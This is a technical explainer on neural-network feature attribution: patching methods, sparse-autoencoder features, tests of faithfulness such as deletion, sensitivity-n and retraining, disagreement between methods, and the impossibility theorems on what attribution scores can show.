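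Suppose G1 depends equally on P1 and P2, and G2 depends 0.6 on G1 and 0.4 on P3. P1 then gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, P2 also gets 0.3, and P3 gets 0.4. In matrix form, if A holds the scores from step 2, the total influence is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where Aᵏ covers the routes with k steps. The series ends by itself because no sentence can influence an earlier one.

The researchers tested CAGE with five attribution methods on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one data set, the model must repeat some of the facts in a prompt. Another contains arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences inserted, and the third, MorehopQA, requires several steps of reasoning about a long text.

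The main reported result is an average gain of 40% over row attribution in coverage on the arithmetic problems, with a maximum of 134%. Coverage is the share of relevant sentences that get between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. The gain depends heavily on the underlying method, averaging about 90% when the scores come from removing sentences but only about 4% for integrated gradients.

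Coverage is also a weak test, because a map that gives every sentence the same score achieves full coverage whenever a problem has no more irrelevant sentences than relevant ones. This would happen in the researchers' printed example, where relevant and irrelevant sentences alternate. Their deletion tests provide stronger evidence. The researchers removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how fast the probability of the output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% on the facts and MorehopQA and 16% on the arithmetic problems.

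Because of the normalisation, a sentence that counts against the answer gets zero, and the scores always add up to 1, whether the prompt changed the output a lot or hardly at all. Walker and Ewetz found that negative or unnormalised scores can grow uncontrollably as they are multiplied along the routes. They also acknowledge that the chaining is linear and doesn't describe the network's internal computation. For example, if G1 takes its number from one prompt sentence and its wording from another, and G2 uses only the number, CAGE would still pass credit for G2 to both prompt sentences.

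### Replacing an activation

Researchers can find out which parts of a network matter by changing an activation and observing the output. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". They then repeat the first run with one component's activation copied from the second. If the model now prefers "is" to "are", that component carried information about the number of keys. The second prompt, called the corrupted prompt, is the baseline, so the replacement activation is one the network actually produces.

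Each component requires its own forward pass. GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and MLP blocks (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, a 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion neuron activations (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

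Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects together. Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and L the output. The estimate is the first-order one:

change in L ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a,

with the derivative taken on the original prompt. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components. Apart from the sign, it is gradient times input with the corrupted prompt as the baseline, so it also fails when the output has saturated.

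Attention saturates easily. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and s is the first token's attention logit minus the second's. The weight on the first token is then L = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If s is 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, replacing the original value with the corrupted one lowers L from 0.998 to 0.119. But the slope of L at s = 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.02.

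### Repairs for saturation

Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over several blends of the two prompts' word vectors, as integrated gradients do. They call the method edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and find that five blends are enough. Kramár and colleagues instead recompute the attention weights exactly for each replaced query or key, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

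If blending the prompts moves s evenly from −2 to 6, the methods give these results:

| Method | Change in L |
|---|---|
| Actual replacement | −0.88 |
| Attribution patching | −0.02 |
| Five steps, including the original prompt | −0.78 |
| Five steps, including the corrupted prompt | −0.94 |
| Recomputed attention weights | −0.88 |

Hanna and colleagues' formula includes the original prompt, while the one in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) includes the corrupted prompt. This choice makes a visible difference when there are so few steps, but both versions are far better than the gradient alone.

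In a deep network, activations don't necessarily change evenly as the word vectors do, so EAP-IG is not an exact path integral for each component. Blending the activations themselves would come closer, but requires repeating the computation for every layer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, compares the two versions on eleven combinations of model and task. Blending the word vectors did at least as well on ten of them, so the extra computation brought little benefit.

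The averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the output. The divergence from the original prediction is at its minimum, zero, on the original prompt, so its gradient there is zero and plain attribution patching would give every component a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues used the scores to select circuits, which are small sets of connections meant to reproduce a behaviour on their own. They tested each circuit by replacing the activations on all other connections with those from the corrupted prompt. On six tasks with GPT-2 Small, circuits from EAP-IG preserved the behaviour at least as well as those from attribution patching. Circuits chosen by actually replacing activations sometimes did better than both. Yet circuits from attribution patching overlapped strongly with ones researchers had found by hand, so overlap with a known circuit is not enough to show that a new one works.

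Kramár and colleagues describe another failure, which averaging doesn't directly address. A component can raise the output directly and lower it through later layers. If the two effects are 10 and −9, the true total is 1. Overestimating the size of the second effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.1, so the component looks unimportant. Their remedy blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. It needs an extra backward pass for each layer and loses the sign of the effect.

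They recommend using the estimates to choose candidates, then replacing the activations of the highest-ranked components to check their effects. This catches components that the estimates overrate. To look for important components that the estimates missed, they replace the activations of random groups of the remaining components and use the results to bound the size of any effects still missed.

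### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation. Its rules hold the LayerNorm divisor constant and replace the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. Like attribution patching, it takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

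They compared both estimates with actual replacement on 100 pairs of prompts. In each, two people go somewhere, one gives the other an object, and the model has to name the recipient. The table shows the correlations for four of the eight models. AtP stands for attribution patching. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

| Model | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | Attention outputs, RelP | MLP outputs, AtP | MLP outputs, RelP |
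|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models, with the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small as the only exception. RelP's correlations were lowest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the high values for GPT-2 may not hold for larger networks.

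RelP doesn't correct for every kind of saturation. These experiments used no special rule for attention, so the coefficients still contain the ordinary slope of the softmax. In the two-token example, RelP would also predict a change of −0.02. RelP also requires the user to choose rules for each architecture, whereas EAP-IG needs only gradients.

All these patching methods require a corrupted prompt that aligns with the original token by token, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes for EAP and its variants. Such a prompt is easy to write for a sentence about keys, but there may be none for a free-form answer. Layer-wise target propagation also scores components but needs only the original prompt.

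### Sparse-autoencoder features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its score hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. Each pattern, called a feature, ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as a plural subject.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used such features to study how Pythia-70M, a small language model, matches verbs to their subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The circuits chosen by RelP preserved the behaviour about as well as those chosen by integrated gradients with ten steps, and RelP used less computation.

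Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained two probes (small classifiers) on 32,768 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small to predict whether a film review is positive. One probe was a logistic regression and the other a network with 32 hidden units. They then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to each probe's output. To test the scores, they strengthened each of 116 frequently active features inside GPT-2 and measured how the logit of "wonderful" changed relative to that of "awful".

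| Score | Importance, logistic regression | Direction, logistic regression | Importance, small network | Direction, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41 | −0.01 | – |

These are rank correlations with the measured effects, computed without the sign for importance and with it for direction. SHAP's agreement on importance is moderate and statistically significant, but its agreement on direction is indistinguishable from zero.

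SHAP's scores may still describe the probes accurately, and for the logistic regression they are exact Shapley values. But the intervention measured GPT-2's own output, and GPT-2 need not use a feature the way a separately trained classifier does.

The averaging also helps explain the result for direction. For the logistic regression, each SHAP score is the probe's weight times the feature's distance from its mean over 100 training sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed scores over 2,000 other sentences from the same collection, so each average is the weight times the difference between two sample means of the same feature. The sign of that difference is largely due to chance. The weight alone avoids this problem, and it agreed with the measured direction at 0.41. SHAP scores for the small network tend to cancel in the same way, because swapping an input with its baseline negates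 them.

Scores for individual sentences avoid this cancellation. Among the features active in a sentence, these scores correlated with the direction of the measured effect at 0.14 for the logistic regression and 0.09 for the small network. These correlations are weak, but better than those of the averaged scores in the same test. The experiment covers one small model, one layer and one task.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the score was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, but none enough to stand out.

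## Testing a map against the model

A trained network comes with no list of correct attribution scores, so a user can test a map only indirectly. Deng and colleagues note that no test of faithfulness is widely accepted as objective, and that different tests often lead to different conclusions. It makes sense to run the tests that take the least computation first, because a map that fails one may not be worth testing further.

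### Randomising the weights

A map of a network's prediction should depend on what the network has learned. To check this, a user can destroy the learning and see whether the map changes:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue towards the input, one layer at a time, until all the weights are random.
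4. Compare each new map with the original, for example by rank correlation.

If the map hardly changes, it mostly describes the input. Deng and colleagues cite a proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, only recovers the input image. Such a map can show a sharp outline of a bird whatever the network has learned. Fong and colleagues' extremal masks passed this kind of test.

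A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights. The gradient map also depends on them, yet it gives a score of zero in the saturation example. Reversing the sign of every score would not change the test's result, because it would reverse both maps.

Gradient times input can appear to fail the randomisation test because the input is one of its factors. Suppose a picture has values (0, 0, 1, 1), and the gradients for the two bright pixels are 3 and 1 in the trained network but 1 and 2 in the randomised one. The maps are (0, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 2). Their correlation is 0.49, although the ranking of the two bright pixels has reversed. Comparing only the pixels that differ from the baseline avoids this problem. Some similarity may also come from the architecture, since a convolutional network with random weights still combines neighbouring pixels.

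### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. If the highest-scoring features are the ones that matter, the output falls quickly and the area under the output curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the features in the same order, so a large area is better.

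Two related measures use only a few cut-offs. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in output when the top-ranked features are removed, and sufficiency is the average fall when only those features remain. If the output is 0.9 for the whole text, 0.3 without the top words and 0.8 with only the top words, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1. A better map has higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency.

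Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, ran these tests on Tev1-0.8B, a small language model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The 100 inputs came from e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and from artificial descriptions of emergency patients, where it decides how urgent the case is. The model answered a multiple-choice question and a yes-or-no question about each input. The table gives the areas under the deletion and insertion curves when words are simply deleted:

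| Task and question | Area | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, choice | Deletion | 0.320 | 0.238 | 0.197 | 0.510 |
| | Insertion | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.493 |
| e-SNLI, yes or no | Deletion | 0.511 | 0.399 | 0.359 | 0.666 |
| | Insertion | 0.854 | 0.835 | 0.842 | 0.657 |
| Patients, choice | Deletion | 0.197 | 0.152 | 0.122 | 0.561 |
| | Insertion | 0.808 | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.502 |
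| Patients, yes or no | Deletion | 0.328 | 0.194 | 0.211 | 0.643 |
| | Insertion | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.932 | 0.604 |

LIME and KernelSHAP, which fit their scores to many coalitions of words, did better than occlusion in all four deletion tests and had higher comprehensiveness in all four settings. On the e-SNLI choice question, comprehensiveness was 0.658 for KernelSHAP and 0.591 for occlusion. But occlusion had the best insertion area for both e-SNLI questions. Delaunay writes that the coalition methods also consistently had lower sufficiency, but on the e-SNLI choice question LIME scored 0.289 and occlusion 0.277.

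The coalition methods had two advantages over occlusion. They could evaluate up to 512 coalitions per input, while occlusion needs only one evaluation per word and one for the full text. They also learn from inputs with many words missing, like those in the deletion test. This counts in their favour for users who want to know the effect of removing groups of words, but matters less for users interested in single words. The audit included no gradient maps, so it can't show whether coalition methods beat those.

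### Removal that disturbs the network

Output may fall during a deletion test because the input has become unfamiliar to the model, rather than because evidence was lost. Comparing the result with deletion in a random order helps to separate the two causes. Delaunay repeated the measurements with each removed word replaced by the placeholder "[MASK]", which did not appear in the pre-training data of the models used in the audit.

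For the e-SNLI choice question, the placeholder lowered KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness from 0.658 to 0.584 but raised that of a random order from 0.195 to 0.297, so KernelSHAP's lead shrank from 0.463 to 0.287. The random order's comprehensiveness rose in all four settings, which suggests that the placeholder disturbs the model wherever it appears. A test that reports only the method's score would not show this.

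Sufficiency can be equally hard to interpret. For the emergency patients, KernelSHAP's sufficiency was negative on both questions, meaning that the top words alone gave a higher probability than the whole description. Delaunay concludes that neutral sentences lower the model's certainty. That is plausible, but a short list of alarming medical words is also an unusual input, so the model's confidence on such a list may be weak evidence of how it processes full descriptions.

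Deletion tests also favour maps whose baseline matches the method of removal, as Sturmfels and colleagues found with blurring. A user can reduce this bias by repeating the test with several kinds of removal and trusting only the rankings that hold for all of them.

Nonlinear methods generally do better than gradients in these tests, as in Kim and colleagues' results for ImageNet and Jantsch and colleagues' results for Llama. But the tests use only the order of the features, so they can't show whether a score of 0.6 is correct or whether one feature should get twice the credit of another.

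### Sensitivity-n

Removing features in ranked order can favour different methods depending on how many features are removed. In a 2017 experiment on a handwritten digit, Ancona and colleagues found that removing pixels in the order ranked by occlusion changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the integrated gradients ranking had produced the larger change. They suggest that occlusion better captures the effect of each pixel alone, while integrated gradients better captures the combined effect of several pixels.

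Sensitivity-n is a direct test of an attribution method against the model. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the sum of their scores equals the change in output when all n are set to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a baseline of zeros.

Take again f = x₁x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, while occlusion gives 1, 1 and 1. These are the sums for some of the possible sets:

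| Features removed | Fall in output | Sum, integrated gradients or Shapley | Sum, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| all three | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Occlusion is always right when one feature is removed, and complete methods are always right when all features are removed. No method can be right for every number of removed features, n, unless the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. If the scores are right for single features, each score must equal the effect of removing that feature alone. If they are also right for pairs, the effect of removing two features must equal the sum of their separate effects, so the two features can't interact.

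In practice, the test measures how close a method comes to passing. For each set size n, up to about 80% of the features, Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of n features from an input and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the changes in output. They then averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs. In every experiment, the correlation for occlusion was highest for small sets and fell steadily as n grew. Ancona and colleagues recommended integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or relevance propagation for larger sets.

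The results did not always favour nonlinear methods. In a fully connected digit classifier with tanh units, gradient times input matched occlusion more closely than the other gradient-based methods did. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, were poor at predicting whether a pixel would raise or lower the output. Integrated gradients also did poorly on single features in You and colleagues' 2025 tests on BERT, where its scores were almost unrelated to leave-one-out scores.

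The correlation can be high even when the sums are wrong. In the example above, the three pairs of features lower the output by 1, 2 and 2, and the sums for integrated gradients are 1, 1.5 and 1.5. The correlation is 1, although two of the sums are too low. The test can also miss a joint effect between two neighbouring pixels, because a random set rarely contains both. With 784 pixels and sets of 78, the chance is about 1%. Larger sets contain both more often, but they produce images that look less like real ones.

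### Retraining without the top features

Retraining is meant to avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The procedure, known as ROAR (remove and retrain), is as follows:

1. Compute a map for every example in the training and test data.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked features in each example with an uninformative value, such as the mean.
3. Train a new network on the altered training data and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
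4. Repeat with randomly chosen features, and compare the loss of accuracy.

Because the new network was trained on altered images, they are no longer outside its training distribution. If its accuracy falls more than it does after random removal, the top-ranked features carried information about the class that the remaining features don't provide.

Accuracy after retraining depends on the data and the new network, but the map was supposed to explain the old one. Suppose x₁ matches the correct label in 80% of cases and x₂ in 90%, and a network has learned to use only x₁. A correct map gives all the credit to x₁. When x₁ is removed, the new network learns to use x₂, and accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. A wrong map that credits x₂ does better in the test, because removing x₂ leaves accuracy at 80%.

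Duplicated features cause a similar problem. If x₁ and x₂ are identical, removing either one leaves accuracy unchanged, even if the old network depended entirely on the one removed. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map precisely marks the strokes of a handwritten 3 and the test paints them grey, the new network can learn to recognise a grey 3.

Retraining is also slow. Testing five methods at five levels of removal, with three runs for each combination, requires training 75 networks. Retraining is more useful for comparing methods across a data set than for checking the map of one prediction.

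### Shapes hidden in noise

Researchers can avoid removal altogether by creating data in which they know the relevant features. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, hid T-shaped and L-shaped figures in noisy images of 64 × 64 pixels. They designed four tasks, only one of which a linear model can solve effectively:

- Linear: the image contains either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
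- Multiplicative: the shapes are in the same places but change the strength of the background.
- Moving: the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.
- XOR: both shapes are always present. In one class they are both brighter or both darker than the background, and in the other class one is brighter and one darker.

In the XOR task, the brightness of either shape alone gives no information about the class. Each task had three types of background: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination of task and background and trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They counted a model as having learned the task if it reached 80% accuracy.

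They then compared sixteen attribution methods with four maps that don't depend on the model: random numbers, the image itself with negative values set to zero, and the outputs of two edge detectors. One of their measures is the share of a map's total importance that lies on the shapes. In the tasks with fixed positions, the two shapes cover at least an eighth of the image, so a map of random numbers should score at least an eighth on this measure.

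Popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random numbers or edge detectors. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a map to find the part of an image related to the class. It is weaker evidence that the maps misdescribe the networks, because Clark and colleagues count a pixel as important only if it is statistically associated with the class or belongs to the shape by construction.

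Using pixels outside the shape can make a network more accurate. Suppose a pixel on the shape has the value x₁ = s + n, where s is the signal and n is background noise, and a nearby pixel x₂ outside the shape contains only n. The output x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. With s = 1 and n = 0.5, the pixels are 1.5 and 0.5, and their contributions relative to a zero baseline are 1.5 and −0.5. The benchmark counts x₂'s score as a false positive because x₂ by itself is unrelated to the class. But setting x₂ to zero would change the output from 1 to 1.5, so a map of this model should include x₂.

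Clark and colleagues call such pixels suppressors, and smoothed the noise to create them. They consider it undesirable to give suppressors any importance. That is reasonable for a doctor looking for signs of disease in a scan, but not for a developer who wants to know what the network uses. They also acknowledge that a network may correctly rely on only part of a shape, so they chose measures that penalise missing pixels less than extra ones.

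Maps for different architectures could also differ greatly, even on the same task. The benchmark can't measure how much of this difference comes from the methods, because the networks may have solved the task in different ways.

### Simulated tables

With tabular data, researchers can know the size of each contribution as well as its location. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated data in which the target is the sum of twelve features' separate effects, plus noise. They trained networks on 200 such data sets. For each feature, they measured the correlation between its attribution scores and its true effects over 1,000 test rows.

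For numerical features, the correlations of the gradient map and SmoothGrad with the true effects varied widely around zero. Gradient times input did well for linear effects but much less well for nonlinear ones. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, expected gradients and DeepSHAP followed the true effects closely in all settings if the data were scaled in a standard way or the baseline was each feature's mean.

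The gradient fails here because it measures a feature's slope, while the question is about the feature's effect. If the effect is 2x, the slope is correctly 2 in every row, but a constant can't correlate with an effect that changes with x.

The gradient did much better when Koenen and Wright tested which features matter at all. They simulated 20 features, half of which had no effect, and selected the ten with the largest absolute scores under each method in every row. Random picks would be right half the time. The gradient separated the two groups almost perfectly for linear effects and categorical features, and did very well for nonlinear effects even with little training data. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the mean as baseline were noticeably worse. A feature with the effect 2x always has a slope of 2, but it contributes only 0.02 when x is 0.01, so its contribution can rank below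 the small errors that a network makes on useless features.

One version of DeepSHAP was the most reliable of the nonlinear methods, and it beat the gradient on nonlinear effects when the training set was large. A user who only needs to sort useful features from useless ones may therefore gain little from a nonlinear method. However, the simulations contained no joint effects or correlated features, the conditions where nonlinear methods differ most from one another.

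### Planted trigger words

Delaunay tested joint effects by planting a rule in the instructions to a language model. The model had to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if the note contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Without the rule, the probability of an emergency classification was below 2%. The comparison covered four models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and included only the cases in which a model followed the rule. The smallest model followed it 34% of the time, and the others 88% to 94%.

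The table shows the share of the code words that each method ranked at the top, where the number of top places equals the number of code words:

| Rule | Cases | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 22 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Both of two words | 26 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.231 |
| Either of two words | 28 | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
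| Any of three words | 28 | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 0.405 |

When either of two words was enough for the prediction, deleting one left the probability at 0.97 or higher. Occlusion therefore assigned the words little importance, while KernelSHAP, which also evaluated notes with both words deleted, identified them every time. With three words, LIME did worse than occlusion even though it evaluates coalitions, so how a method weights the coalitions also matters.

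Scores for single words don't reveal the rule, because the Shapley value divides the credit equally between two code words whether the model needs both or only one. To distinguish these cases, Delaunay computed interactions between pairs of words. For the rule with three words, the interactions identified the correct structure in 57% of cases when computed from probabilities and in 89% when computed from log-odds, where saturation is weaker. For the rule that required both words, probabilities did slightly better, with 100% compared with 92%.

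These tests use short notes with a few decisive words, which suits coalition methods. Occlusion did better on the ordinary emergency descriptions. Of its top-ranked words, 55% to 56% came from the sentences containing the decisive symptoms, compared with 48% to 49% for KernelSHAP and about 33% for a random order. However, the model may have used other words, even though those symptoms should have decided the case.

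### How far methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. In the published version, Krishna et al. (2024) report that practitioners often settle such conflicts with improvised rules of thumb. According to Sarpong and Commey, the study compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

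Koenen and Wright found similar disagreement on COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. They attribute it mainly to baselines. In one of their simulations, a feature has a mean of 2 and contributes its own value to the target. When the feature equals 2, its score is 2 with a baseline of zero and 0 with the mean as baseline. Both scores are correct, but changing the baseline can move the feature from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

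Their experiments support this explanation for sums of separate effects. In such a sum, changing the baseline shifts a feature's score by the same amount in every row. This lowers the agreement between rankings but not the correlation with the true effects. Because these sums contain no joint effects, the simulations couldn't reveal disagreement over how to divide joint effects, or show how much of that disagreement exists in real data. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to both the treatment of joint effects and the way methods fill in absent features. It also shows that dependence between features can cause disagreement even without joint effects.

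The tests can also conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are now so many measures that users still don't know how to choose a method. If two tests rank the methods differently, the user can give more weight to the one that more closely resembles the intended use. Removing features one at a time is more relevant for someone who will act on single features, and deleting large groups is more relevant for someone who will discard most of the features.

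Some differences between maps come from the models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared, across 20 data sets, pairs of models that made the same predictions. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed in at least one of their three most important features, and in 8.0% they had none of the three in common. When one model was tree-based and the other linear, 87.6% of the pairs had at least one difference. Two accurate models can rely on different features, so a map of one model can be correct even if it contradicts the map of the other.

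## What an attribution allows one to conclude

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common inferences from attribution scores are invalid, even when the scores are exact, if the method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and Shapley values are. A positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the output is unaffected by the feature.

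### Equal scores, opposite slopes

One feature is enough to show this. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 2 and three functions that a small ReLU network can compute:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 4 ReLU(x − 1)

h(x) = x + 5 ReLU(1 − x)

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| h | 5 | 2 | −3 | 1 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output for 2 minus the output for 0, so every complete method gives these scores. The scores for f and g are equal, but raising x from 2 to 2.5 raises f by 0.5 and lowers g by 0.5. The functions f and h are identical from x = 1 onward, yet their scores have opposite signs. The gradient at x = 2 correctly shows whether each of the three functions rises or falls as x increases.

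The same construction can produce any score s. Replacing g between x = 0 and x = 1 with a straight line from (0, 2 − s) to (1, 3) gives a score of s and leaves the function unchanged from x = 1 onward, so it still falls near x = 2. Linearity extends this to models with many features, because in a sum of single-feature functions each feature gets the score of its own function.

### The theorem and its assumptions

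Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a test between two descriptions of the model. The user sees the scores and has to decide, for example, whether the output rises or falls as one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. The test has one success rate for models whose output rises and another for models whose output falls, each measured on the model of that kind for which the user does worst. A user who ignores the scores and answers "rises" with probability p has success rates of p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for reading complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total. The functions f and g have the same score, so any rule answers "rises" equally often for both. Because the correct answers for f and g differ, the rule's success rates on them add up to 1.

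The proof assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of ±δ around the input. A baseline of 1.8 would violate this for δ = 0.5, and g's score would then be 2 − 2.2 = −0.2, which has the same sign as the local slope. The proof also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either local behaviour with straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for them dividing the score by x − x′ gives the slope exactly.

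The theorem applies at every input that meets these conditions. Fokkema and colleagues had earlier shown that continuous attribution methods can fail near a decision boundary, where the right direction of change switches.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a medical example of the reading they warn against. A study of cancer trials concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. The theorem doesn't apply here, because it covers only features with more than a few possible values, and a criterion is either applied or dropped. But the conclusion doesn't follow for yes-or-no features either. Suppose the output is 1 if exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature first raises the output by 1 and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so both Shapley values average to zero. Yet when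 both features are present, removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

### What the score does establish

In the one-feature example, the score of 2 is how much higher the output is at the input x = 2 than at the baseline x = 0. The theorem instead concerns changes from the input to nearby points. With several features, each score is a share of the change in output from baseline to input, and that share depends on how the method divides joint effects among the features.

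With a fixed baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give zero to any feature the function doesn't depend on. So if the exact score of a watermark on an X-ray is not zero, the output depends on the watermark somewhere between the baseline and the input. A score of zero doesn't show that the output is independent of the watermark, because positive and negative effects may have cancelled. Under conditional removal, a non-zero score doesn't show dependence either, because features that the function doesn't depend on can receive credit.

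*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effect of each change the user specifies, within a tolerance the user also sets. For g, the score exactly predicts the effect of setting x to 0. Someone who reads the score as a slope of 1 would predict that raising x to 2.5 increases the output by 0.5, but the output falls by 0.5.

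Madsen and colleagues also require that the model be trained to handle the altered inputs. Their own language model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in masked tokens, so its training data included inputs with masked tokens. This makes the effect of removing a token more meaningful, but it doesn't show what would happen if another word replaced the token.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The theorem shows that no guarantee holds for every model in a class, but a trained network is not an arbitrary member of its class. How much this matters depends partly on who supplies the explanation. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a blog post, relays a distinction between cooperative settings, where the provider and the user both want an accurate explanation, and adversarial ones, such as a lender with little motive to reveal why it refused a loan. Worst-case functions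 are a concern if the lender can choose the model. A developer debugging a network needs to know how often the inference fails in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues compare the signs of the attribution score and the slope at x = 1 for functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the signs differ in at least a quarter of cases when the average of Xⁿ over the baselines X is between 1/2 and 1. However, their proof also assumes that the average baseline is zero, which the statement omits. For n = 2 and two equally likely baselines, −0.8 and 0.8, the signs differ in about 31% of cases. If 0.8 is the only baseline, they differ in only about 2%, because the score then measures a change close to the input.

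Their experiments used eight data sets. Five were tables: the origin of wines, credit approvals, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria, and the age of abalone. Three were collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. For each data set they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test inputs. To find the true local behaviour, they moved one feature at a time to 20 evenly spaced values within 10% of its range on either side. The scores had to answer two questions:

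- Recourse: is the output higher on average when the feature increases than when it decreases? The test answered yes if the score exceeded a threshold.
- Spurious features: does the output vary more than it did in 80% of a set of comparison cases? The test answered yes if the size of the score exceeded a threshold.

The researchers tried 40 thresholds for each test. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better or worse than random guessing in almost all the experiments. On some of the tabular datasets, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing, though not reliably. On the images, where they sampled ten pixels per test, every method was close to guessing. They suggest that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for local slopes to be informative.

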